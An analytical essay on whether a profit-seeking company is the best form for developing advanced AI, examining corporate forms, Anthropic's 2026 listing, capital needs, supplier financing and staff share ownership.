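# Is a profit-seeking company the best organisational form for developing advanced AI?

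## Which corporate forms AI developers use, and what a corporate form decides

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains some of the most capable AI systems in existence. Nearly all are companies that sell shares to investors, pay their staff partly in shares and try to make a profit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the latest of them to join the stock market. Its initial public offering (first sale of shares to the public) was the largest on record, and its shares began trading on the US exchange Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026).

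Defenders of the profit-seeking company argue that it can raise more money and hire better people than any alternative now available, and that its managers are watched by investors who stand to lose if those managers make mistakes. OpenAI makes the first two claims about itself in *Our structure*, its account of its 2025 reorganisation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on the day of the listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first* (2026). He argued that a stronger financial position only strengthens the company's resolve to do the right thing, and he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe.

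Critics answer that the same features push a developer towards speed and weaken any purpose other than profit. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the share price will react when a safety decision hurts profits, giving investors reasons to press the company. Neither man had much evidence. Amodei has a large stake in the company he was vouching for, and Tallarita was predicting the behaviour of a firm that had been publicly traded for two days.

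### What a corporate form settles

An organisation's corporate form determines in law who receives its surplus, who appoints and removes its directors, and to whom the directors owe their duties.

The surplus is what remains after a company has paid its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes. In an ordinary company it belongs to the holders of equity, or ownership shares. If a company has only one kind of share, someone with 1% of the shares gets 1% of any dividend, and 1% of whatever remains if the company closes and pays off its creditors.

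For AI developers this surplus lies mostly in the future, and people disagree about whether it exists yet. The Korea Times calls Anthropic unprofitable. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls it profitable. He attributes the reported loss of about $80 billion to the revaluation of notes that convert into shares, and puts cash flow in the first half of 2026 at a positive $3.9 billion. Both descriptions may be defensible, since positive cash flow is not the same as profit. Either way, investors who buy the shares today are mainly buying a claim on money the company has yet to earn.

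A nonprofit has no equity holders and is subject to a non-distribution constraint, which means it may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, for example, can spend a surplus on research, but its directors cannot share it among themselves. A cooperative pays out its surplus to members who work for it or trade with it, usually in proportion to their work or trade. Each member normally has one vote, however much capital they put in. Mondragon, a group of worker cooperatives in the Basque Country, is the best-known large example.

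Directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest spending and can hold back a product. Shareholders normally elect them, but a company can divide its shares into classes with different votes and economic rights, so that votes and money go to different people. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has five classes, only one of which was on sale to the public. Another class consists of a single share, which the founders hold through a company of their own. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the listing, that share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits.

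Directors owe a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and those it serves. A director who steers a contract to a supplier that she secretly owns has breached it. In an ordinary company, the duty in practice means serving the shareholders, while in a nonprofit it means serving the organisation's stated purpose. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's registration document, for example, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law requires directors to strike this balance, so The Korea Times slightly understates the obligation when it describes a PBC as a company that pledges to do so. How effective the requirement is depends on who can enforce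 it.

Corporate forms differ in who receives the surplus, who appoints the board and to whom the directors owe their duties. In an ordinary company with one kind of share, the answer to all three is the shareholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) changes only the directors' duties, while special share classes change only who appoints the board. OpenAI's capped-profit arrangement, used from 2019 to 2025, changed who received the surplus by limiting investors' returns and sending any excess to a nonprofit. Under foundation ownership, a nonprofit foundation controls a trading company, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, so a body with no private owners has the power to appoint directors. In a state-run project, a government takes the owner's place. Someone who objects to "the profit-seeking company" may object to only one of these three features,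 and the remedy depends on which one.

Shareholders can also sell their shares, so the people with a claim on the surplus can change without any decision by the board. A secondary market is any market where investors trade existing shares, with no new money going to the company. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading, above the offer price of $83, but Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that those trades were between investors and did not change the amount Anthropic had raised.

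When a company first sells shares to the public, existing holders can sell some of theirs alongside the company's new ones. Anthropic sold 956,351,354 of the 980,000,000 shares in its offering, and existing holders sold the rest, according to Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*. At $83 a share, about $2 billion of the $81.3 billion that NPR says was raised went to those holders rather than to Anthropic.

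Staff at an unlisted company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange. Many such companies instead hold tender offers, which are organised sales in which staff or early investors can sell shares at a set price. In October 2025, according to press reports, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

### Who owns and controls the main developers

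The table is current as of early December 2026. Ai2's models trail the leading ones by some distance, so it is not a frontier developer, but the table includes it as an example of a nonprofit that develops AI.

| Developer | Legal form | Who holds the equity | Who controls the board | Listed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit foundation | OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, staff, other investors | OpenAI Foundation | No |
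| Anthropic | PBC | Founders, staff, business partners, public investors | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; founders dominate the vote for the rest | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Division of Google, whose parent Alphabet is an ordinary company | Alphabet's shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with a majority of Alphabet's votes | Yes, through Alphabet |
| Meta | Ordinary company | Mark Zuckerberg, staff, public investors | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority of votes | Yes |
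| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary company | SpaceX's shareholders | Elon Musk, with a majority of SpaceX's votes | Yes, through SpaceX |
| Mistral | French private company | Founders, staff and investors, among them the chip-equipment maker ASML | Its shareholders | No |
| DeepSeek | Chinese private company | Mainly its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and entities tied to his hedge fund, High-Flyer | Liang Wenfeng | No |
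| Ai2 | Nonprofit | Nobody | Its own board | No |

Some of these entries change over time. OpenAI says that when it reorganised in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the equity, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. Microsoft's share had fallen to 24% by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). The Foundation's share has probably fallen too, because each sale of new shares dilutes existing holders. Its equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

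The Foundation's control does not depend on that percentage. OpenAI says the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, says that only the Foundation can appoint directors, but that others can also remove them. OpenAI remains unlisted, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) says its offering is expected in the first half of 2027.

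xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has changed form most often for its age. It began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that xAI had given up that status by May 2024. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then acquired it in February 2026, as JawaPos' *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026) mentions. The merger also changed what xAI's investors owned. Humain, a Saudi company that had put $3 billion into xAI, expected its stake to become equity in SpaceX, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). An investor who wanted to back an AI laboratory ended up with a piece of a rocket business.

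DeepSeek may be next to change. High-Flyer funded it for most of its existence, but Nairametrics reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek was close to a $12 billion funding round, which would give outside investors a substantial claim on its surplus.

In all four listed groups in the table (Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic), the founders have a majority of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders cannot vote the management out. If investors discipline these managers at all, they must do it by selling their shares, which lowers the price, or by declining to buy when the company next needs money. Arguments for the profit-seeking company that rely on shareholders electing good directors therefore hardly apply to these companies, and the same is true of criticisms that assume anonymous investors can outvote a reluctant founder.

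The table contains no cooperative and no state-run developer. These forms may be unable to develop advanced AI, but it may also be that the people who start AI companies prefer forms in which founders can become very rich, or that investors refuse to fund anything else. Until we know which explanation is right, the absence of these forms is only weak evidence that they are unsuitable.

### What "best available" means

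Whether a profit-seeking company is the "best available" form depends on how it compares with other forms that somebody could actually adopt. A critic therefore needs to show that AI companies cut more corners than a nonprofit or a government laboratory would. Companies raise the most money, but a defender still needs to show that outsiders gain from how companies spend it.

The available forms depend on who is choosing. The founder of a new AI developer can pick any form the law offers. OpenAI, which investors recently valued at $1.25 trillion, has far less freedom, because its shareholders would expect compensation for giving up their claims and hardly anyone could afford to pay it. A legislature has more options than either, because it can change the duties of directors for every company at once.

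The hardest complication is that the effect of a developer's corporate form depends on what its rivals do. Suppose a developer adopts a form that makes it very careful, and it falls a year behind as a result. If its rivals carry on as before, less careful organisations now build the most capable systems, and the careful form has protected very few people. The result could be quite different if every developer had adopted the same form. The best form for one company among competitors can therefore be a poor choice for the industry as a whole.

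Amodei's pledge on the day Anthropic listed sounds unconditional. From the registration document, thezvi concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other developers do not, but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. The pledge and this conclusion are hard to reconcile unless one assumes that the necessary delays will be short.

Another weakness of comparing existing developers' records is that developers choose their own corporate form. Founders who worry about safety may be more likely to set up a PBC with a trust. If their company then behaves well, the reason may be the founders rather than the structure, which might have no effect under other founders.

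### Five tests

Capital comes first because a developer without it drops out of the comparison. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, and thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. A developer that can raise only a hundredth of this may do useful research, but it will not train frontier systems at the present scale. However, people who think the field is moving too fast may consider slow fundraising an advantage.

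A developer must also recruit and keep a few thousand people whom its rivals would gladly hire. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million each, or perhaps $17 million if the total includes the founders' stakes. A nonprofit cannot offer anything comparable. But Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told NPR that many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its commitment to safety, and she expects the new wealth to raise "the temperature and egos".

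The third test is the quality of decisions, which includes whether the people in charge get accurate information and hear bad news early, and whether anyone can replace them if they are wrong. How an organisation handles its mistakes is better evidence than results alone, because a reckless decision can turn out well by luck.

Care for outsiders is a separate test, since a company can be run well for its shareholders and still harm everyone else. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so does not enter the firm's accounts. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital pays for the damage, while the developer's books may show only the subscription fee. Anthropic's prospectus, as NPR quotes it, warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". A corporate form does well on this test if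 someone with real power inside it has a reason to take such harms into account.

The last question is whether a developer keeps to its purpose under pressure. Its promises are tested when money is short, when a rival has pulled ahead, or when insiders could make a fortune by relaxing a rule. In 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, from general release. Stavros Gadinis of the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the agreement between the company's trust and its founders had helped make this possible, but that it happened when they felt they were leading. The episode is some evidence of good intentions, but much weaker evidence of what the same people would do if a rival were ahead.

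No form is likely to be best on all five criteria, so the choice depends on how one weighs them. Someone who expects AI to cause ordinary harms, which courts and regulators can put right afterwards, will give most weight to capital, talent and competent management. Someone who thinks a single bad release could do irreversible damage will not accept a form that lets the developer compromise its purpose under pressure, even if that form raises much more money.

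## Raising capital by selling shares

The argument that advanced AI needs shareholders usually starts with OpenAI's early finances. OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose backers had pledged $1 billion. In a board statement on why it had to change its structure, OpenAI (2024) says it received $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Elon Musk. Amazon also gave it computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million, and Microsoft and Google each gave at least $50 million worth. The gap does not prove that donors broke their word, because OpenAI said at its launch that it expected to spend only a small fraction of the $1 billion in its first few years. But by 2019 it estimated that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, would cost on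 the order of $10 billion. It did not think donors would give that much, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary, which raised a little over $100 million and then another $1 billion from Microsoft.

The 2019 estimate now looks small compared with actual costs. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. In the following quarter, it spent roughly $9.9 billion, or 58% of its revenue of about $17 billion. At that rate, all the cash that donors ever gave OpenAI would cover about 31 hours of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs.

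### Why donors and lenders stop short

Donors do not get their money back, which limits who can donate. A pension fund is allowed to buy shares in a laboratory but not to give it members' savings.

Lenders have plenty of money too, but they earn only interest however well the borrower does. Suppose a laboratory needs $100 million and has a one-in-five chance of becoming worth $1 billion, but will otherwise be worthless. An investor who pays $100 million for 60% of the shares will end up with $600 million one time in five, an average of $120 million. A lender would also be repaid only one time in five, so it would have to charge 400% interest, for a total repayment of $500 million, to break even. If the laboratory were moderately successful and worth $300 million, that debt would bankrupt it, whereas shareholders would own part of a less valuable company.

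Lenders therefore look for steady income or for something they can seize and resell. Chips are better security than a half-trained model, which is poor security. Hindustan Times describes deals in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom promises to cover the debt if necessary. The lenders are therefore relying on Broadcom at least as much as on Anthropic. One such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion in October 2026.

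Convertible notes are loans that the investor can exchange for shares, so the holder has a lender's claim if the company does badly and a shareholder's gain if it does well. Anthropic owed Amazon $6.2 billion in such notes at the end of June 2026 and could draw up to $77 billion more from Amazon, Broadcom and Google. The chance to convert can be worth far more to the holder than the return on an ordinary loan. Of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of 2026, $94.3 billion came from the increase in value of these notes and similar instruments, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

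OpenAI's board made a narrower claim in December 2024. The company already had investors, whose returns were capped, but the board argued that investors would insist on "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" at the scale it now needed. Fortune (2024) also reported that the structure and the profit cap may have put some investors off. OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion, in what Fortune calls the largest venture capital round in history. But press reports at the time described the money as convertible notes, which investors could reclaim or renegotiate if OpenAI did not restructure and lift the cap. The round therefore gives the board's claim some support, but the board was arguing for a change that would benefit its investors, and it named none who had refused to invest.

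The board's plan also went further than its argument required. Besides introducing ordinary shares, it would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the company, as Engadget's *OpenAI's for-profit plan includes a public benefit corporation* pointed out. OpenAI later dropped that part. Since October 2025 all its stockholders, including the OpenAI Foundation, have shared proportionally in any increase in value, and the Foundation has kept control. OpenAI still secured another $11 billion in November 2026, so although investors may have needed uncapped shares, they did not need the nonprofit to give up control.

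### What Anthropic's listing raised

Anthropic's listing shows how much investors will now pay for shares in a frontier developer. Comparisons with SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, have been muddled because both offerings had two parts. In the base offering, a company and any selling shareholders sell a fixed number of shares. An over-allotment option then lets the banks running the sale buy extra shares at the same price, usually up to 15% more.

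| | Anthropic, November 2026 | SpaceX, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base offering | 980 million shares at $83: $81.3 billion | 555.56 million shares at $135: $75 billion |
| Over-allotment | 147 million shares: $12.2 billion | 83.3 million shares: $11.2 billion |
| Total | $93.5 billion | $85.7 billion, as SpaceX reports it |

The SpaceX figures come from CNA's *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe*. The base offering and the greenshoe shares add up to slightly more than the total, perhaps because SpaceX left out some fees. Anthropic's offering was 8% or 9% larger than SpaceX's, whether we compare the base offerings or the totals. A News concluded that Anthropic's was smaller, but it compared Anthropic's base offering with SpaceX's total.

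Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately, at the same price, to seven companies: Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) puts the total at $119.5 billion. Part of that went to the founders for their own shares, leaving Anthropic with about $117.6 billion before fees.

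Anthropic raised this money cheaply. The base offering was only about 5.8% of the company, according to A News, and the founders kept their majority of the votes. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that investors asked for nearly seven times the shares available. Buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they want, so the real demand was probably lower, but Anthropic could almost certainly have sold more shares.

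The proceeds from the share sales cover roughly 13% of what Anthropic has agreed to buy. Its amended filing of November 10 lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, of which A News attributes about $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, while Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* gives more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045. The Irish Times puts Anthropic's cash after the listing at about $230 billion, which would cover three years of payments at next year's rate but only half of what it owes by 2030, so the rest will have to come from customers.

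Anthropic can get out of some of these commitments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the terms. Anthropic can leave its agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The Google and Amazon agreements are stricter. Anthropic owes at least $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity, unless the supplier breaks the contract.

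Developers have to order computing capacity years before they know how many customers they will have. Amodei said on a podcast in early 2026 that Anthropic would go bankrupt if he were wrong by a year about the rate of growth, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. Selling shares suits that risk because the money doesn't have to be repaid. Anthropic can keep it in reserve in case a forecast is wrong, whereas a loan would make a wrong forecast more dangerous.

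### Other ways to pay

American universities and hospitals, many of them nonprofits, routinely borrow by selling bonds, which they repay from tuition and patients' fees. A nonprofit AI developer could do the same if it had enough paying customers, but it would have difficulty reaching that point. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $4.58 billion in 2025, and it first made an operating profit, of close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. Hardly any lender would have lent it billions based on its 2023 revenue. A nonprofit can also own a trading company, as the OpenAI Foundation does. This offers an alternative to control by investors, but the trading company still raises money by selling them shares.

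Google and Meta have paid for most of their AI work with advertising earnings and have had little need to sell new shares. Google's 2004 listing raised less than $2 billion. A nonprofit with the same advertising business could also fund AI this way, since it could keep its entire surplus. But no nonprofit has built such a business, and a new laboratory cannot wait twenty years to build one. Even Google's and Meta's earnings may no longer be enough. Hindustan Times reported in October 2026 that Meta was seeking to raise as much as $95 billion.

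DeepSeek long relied on funding from the hedge fund High-Flyer, which shows that a developer can produce strong models without selling shares to outsiders. Its recent search for outside investors suggests that High-Flyer's money was no longer enough, or that High-Flyer no longer wanted to carry the risk alone. Governments could fund developers in the same way, and they have more money than a hedge fund.

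Suppliers are currently the most important alternative. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, and Google has invested about $23 billion and promised another $20 billion. Both sell Anthropic computing power. Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic rents through several companies, was due to buy $10 billion of the private placement. Critics call these deals circular because the money a supplier invests can return to it as sales.

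Wall Street Pit's *Nvidia Rejects 'Circular Financing' Claims* describes a November 2025 memo in which Nvidia denied to analysts that it engages in such financing. Nvidia said that its customers pay within 53 days on average and that it does not give them years to pay. The investor Jim Chanos replied that Nvidia was still putting money into loss-making companies so that they would order its chips. He compared it to Lucent, a telecoms equipment maker that financed its own customers in the late 1990s and suffered when they could not pay. Nvidia is right that buying shares is different from lending, but the 53-day figure does not rebut Chanos's criticism, because a customer can pay its bill promptly with money that Nvidia has just invested.

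Investment from Anthropic's own suppliers appears to cover a minority of its computing bill. Google has invested or promised $43 billion, about 38% of the minimum that Anthropic owes it, and Amazon's $33 billion is 30% of the minimum owed to Amazon. Customers, lenders and other investors must supply the rest. If demand for AI disappoints, however, Google and Amazon will lose sales at the same time as their shares in Anthropic lose value.

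Funding from suppliers weakens the case for shareholders less than it might seem, because suppliers have provided far more when they could get shares in return. Cloud companies gave OpenAI credits worth tens of millions when it was a nonprofit, but they have put tens of billions into Anthropic in return for shares or notes that convert into shares. Suppliers also gain influence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud marketplaces, which brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that the three companies can see its pricing and could favour their own models. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review article, argues that AI start-ups trying to preserve a social mission should therefore watch every "equity-compensated actor", not just traditional stockholders.

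### Advanced AI, or the pace of rivals

In 2019 OpenAI estimated what it would cost to build AGI. In December 2024 its board instead wrote that the hundreds of billions that major companies were investing "show what it will really take for OpenAI to continue pursuing the mission". Those investments are evidence of what it costs to keep up with Google and Microsoft, but much weaker evidence of what advanced AI would cost a developer willing to build it later, when chips are cheaper and others have published some of the methods.

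Anthropic's accounts support the same conclusion. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, while at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and internal use. After the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing, the company had about 66% of its revenue left, or nearly $11 billion in six months. That is more than OpenAI once expected to need for the whole task. A developer with this income could pay for a large research programme without selling more shares if it was willing to move more slowly.

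One objection is that this income would not last. Usage-based sales made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and customers who pay by use can quickly switch to a better model. A developer that slowed down alone might therefore earn less. If all the leading developers slowed down together, each could keep its customers and spend less, and there would be much less reason to raise $100 billion at a time.

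The capital argument for a profit-seeking company is strongest in a developer's early years, when it has large costs, few customers and no collateral for a loan, and so needs shareholders or a very rich patron. For a company with Anthropic's present revenue, the argument depends mainly on how fast its rivals are moving.

### What the money obliges a company to do

Selling shares places few legal obligations on a company, which does not have to repay the money or declare a dividend. According to The Irish Times, Anthropic told prospective shareholders not to see their investment in "purely transactional terms". Shareholders who did see it that way could not outvote the founders.

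The practical obligations are heavier. OpenAI's board recalled that by 2020 the company had to show investors that its technology could earn revenue before AGI arrived, so it built its first product. The research laboratory had become a business with customers within about a year of taking $1 billion from Microsoft. Investors can also release money in stages. Google's further $20 billion for Anthropic depends on performance targets, and Amazon has attached conditions to its $15 billion.

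Once the company has spent the money on long contracts, it needs revenue to match. Anthropic's computing costs fell from 251% of revenue in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58% in the third, when its operating margin was minus 3%. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur, told Observer that 4% more revenue would have removed the operating deficit for the nine months. He thought sustaining the margin while buying more capacity would be harder, because each additional dollar of computing has to bring in more than the last. If Anthropic held back a model for six months, it would still have to make its minimum payments to Google and Amazon.

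However, with $230 billion in cash, Anthropic could pay its computing bills through a delay of many months, which gives some support to Amodei's claim that the listing makes caution easier. The cash could not sustain the company through a long fall in revenue.

The Irish Times reports that Anthropic has indicated this was probably its last sale of new shares for the foreseeable future, partly because a listed company can borrow more easily. If so, Anthropic will depend less on the approval of new shareholders and more on its lenders. Shareholders who dislike a delay can sell their shares, but if the delay causes the company to miss a loan payment, its lenders can take it to court.

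## Paying staff in shares and letting them sell

Anthropic also pays staff in shares. In the third quarter of 2026 it made an operating loss of $567 million but reported an adjusted operating profit of $2.46 billion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. The adjusted figure leaves out share-based pay and non-cash gifts to charity, which together came to about $3 billion. Neither required cash, but each new share given to an employee leaves the other shareholders with a smaller fraction of the company.

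Paying staff in shares is most useful to a young AI company. A start-up with little revenue cannot match a Google researcher's salary, but it can offer her a share of its future value. Defenders of share-based pay also argue that it discourages staff from leaving, attracts people who believe in the company, and gives everyone a stake in its success.

### How a share grant works

A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share later. An option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed on the day of the grant, so it is worth using only if the share price rises above that level. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's final prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units. The average of $44 million per employee is based on these counts and is too high because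 option holders must pay the fixed price to get their shares.

The typical holding is much smaller. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites estimates from a marketplace for private shares that about 5,100 of the 5,300 employees hold more than $1 million, 2,800 more than $10 million and nearly 600 more than $100 million. The median employee therefore holds a little over $10 million.

Employees earn, or vest, their shares gradually, commonly over four years, and forfeit any unvested shares when they leave. Suppose an engineer receives $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after two years, she forfeits shares that were worth $2 million when granted. If the share price has tripled since then, leaving costs her $6 million. A rival can offer to replace the forfeited shares, but the more her employer's share price has risen, the more the rival has to pay.

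Competition for staff has weakened some of these terms. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had stopped making new staff wait six months before any of their equity vested.

### Tender offers

Staff who own vested shares in an unlisted company may be rich on paper but short of cash. They may owe tax on the shares before they can sell any to pay it, as Wilson (2026) explains in *AI liquidity*. Tender offers help by letting staff sell some of their shares, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both used them repeatedly.

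| Date | Company | Amount | Company valuation | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | OpenAI | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | Outside investors |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Several hundred million dollars | $61.5 billion | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Outside investors |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $5 billion to $6 billion on offer | About $350 billion | Outside investors |
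| August 2026 | OpenAI | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI |

By June 2026, early staff and investors at the two companies had sold an estimated $14 billion of shares over five years, according to Wilson. OpenAI's employees received more than $9 billion of this through at least eight sales. Most of their share, $8.1 billion, came from the sales of November 2024 and October 2025.

Tender offers can also help a company keep its staff, because the company decides who may take part. In May 2025 Anthropic required two years' service and let each person sell at most 20% of their shares, up to $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. For the 2026 sale it required only 12 months' service, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*.

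It matters who buys the shares. Investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank bought them in OpenAI's two earlier sales, but in August 2026 OpenAI used its own money, as Walter (2026) reports in *OpenAI-Aktie*. It spent $7 billion, equal to nearly 6% of the $122 billion it had raised in March. A company that buys back its staff's shares still pays them in cash, only later and at the new price. Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* presents the sale as a way to ease staff's short-term need for cash, but the sale also used money that OpenAI could have spent on computing or safety research.

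### Anthropic's lock-up

A listing gives staff a permanent market for their shares, but they usually can't sell at once. Under a lock-up, existing holders agree not to sell for a period after the listing, typically three to six months. Anthropic's lock-up is looser at the start, because staff other than the founders could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first results in early 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

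Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives the timetable from a version of the prospectus that predates the offering's enlargement. Staff and some other holders could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Up to 1.6 billion shares become available within 76 days, and up to 3 billion more after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or on the 180th day, whichever comes first. The seven founders must wait about a year to sell most of their shares, but may transfer up to 29% after roughly six months. These are upper limits, and many holders will keep their shares.

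Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 10% before the market opened on their second day of trading, which Gulf News attributed to investors' fear of insider selling. That may be part of the explanation, but Taiwan's main index fell by as much as 6.4% the same day and Nvidia's shares were also down, so Anthropic's shares would probably have fallen anyway.

After the early-2027 sale, most staff will have to sell shares through 10b5-1 plans, named after the American rule that allows them. Employees set the number of shares, the price and the date of sale in advance, during a five-day window around quarterly results. Many must then wait 60 days before the first sale, twice the legal minimum. Companies usually require such plans only for senior managers. Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser to Anthropic employees, told Business Insider that the arrangement could make it easier for executives to discuss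 sensitive information with staff.

If she is right, more people inside Anthropic will hear bad news early and be able to object. But the plans also make it harder for employees to escape the effects of a company decision. An employee who hears that Anthropic will delay a model cannot legally sell shares before the announcement, and under these rules may have to wait months afterwards unless they had already scheduled a sale. This gives them more reason to care whether the delay happens.

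### Does owning shares make people work harder?

Paul Oyer and Scott Schaefer compared three explanations in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (2005). Options might make people work harder, attract people who are optimistic about the firm, or stop people from leaving. They took three sources of data on grants to middle managers, calculated whether the size of the grants made sense under each explanation, and examined which kinds of firm granted options widely. They rejected the explanation that options make people work harder, but found that attracting optimists and retaining staff both fitted the data.

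Arithmetic helps explain their result. An Anthropic employee with $10 million of shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion owns one part in 150,000. If she makes a decision that adds $1 billion to the company's value, her shares gain about $6,700. Few people add that much. If a good year's work adds $1 million, she gains less than $7. But if the company pauses its releases and the share price falls by 20%, she loses $2 million.

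She owns the same fraction of the company in each case. The pause costs her more because it takes $300 billion off the company's value, and one employee acting alone can hardly ever change it by that much. Her shares thus give her little reason to work harder but a strong interest in what the company decides. She has little influence over those decisions by herself, but signing a letter takes a minute and thousands of her colleagues have the same interest.

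Yael Hochberg and Laura Lindsey reached a more favourable conclusion about effort in *Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance* (2010). They found that firms whose non-executive staff had stronger incentives from options later performed better. Because successful firms may grant more options, they used instrumental variables, a statistical method that tries to isolate differences in grants that a firm's own prospects did not cause. The effect was concentrated in firms with fewer employees, firms with more room to grow, and firms that granted options widely. They suggested that colleagues with a shared stake cooperate more and monitor one another, which calculations of individual effort leave out.

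*Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership* (E. Han Kim and Paige Ouimet, 2014) compared productivity and pay before and after American firms adopted employee stock ownership plans, which usually hold shares for workers' retirement. Plans with less than 5% of a firm's shares benefited both workers and shareholders when the firm had a moderate number of employees. The benefits were weaker in firms with many employees, where each person could more easily leave the effort to others. Larger plans had little effect on average, partly because firms often adopted them for reasons other than improving productivity, such as saving cash on wages or winning workers' support against a takeover.

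Like the successful cases, Anthropic is growing fast and grants shares widely, but the options and stock units in its prospectus amount to about 15% of its fully diluted shares, three times Kim and Ouimet's limit for a small plan. None of these researchers studied a workforce in which half the staff had more than $10 million each. People that rich may work hard for quite different reasons, or retire. The evidence that share-based pay helps companies recruit and keep people is decent, and stronger than the evidence that it makes them more productive.

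### Staff who want a high share price

Critics worry that employees' financial interest in the company could sway their collective decisions. An AI developer's employees are often the first to know that a model is dangerous, and they are hard to replace, so they could be a useful check on management. But if a delay would cost most of them millions, they may press management to go ahead. Critics point to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman while a tender offer for employees' shares was pending, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Loyalty to Altman could also explain the threat.

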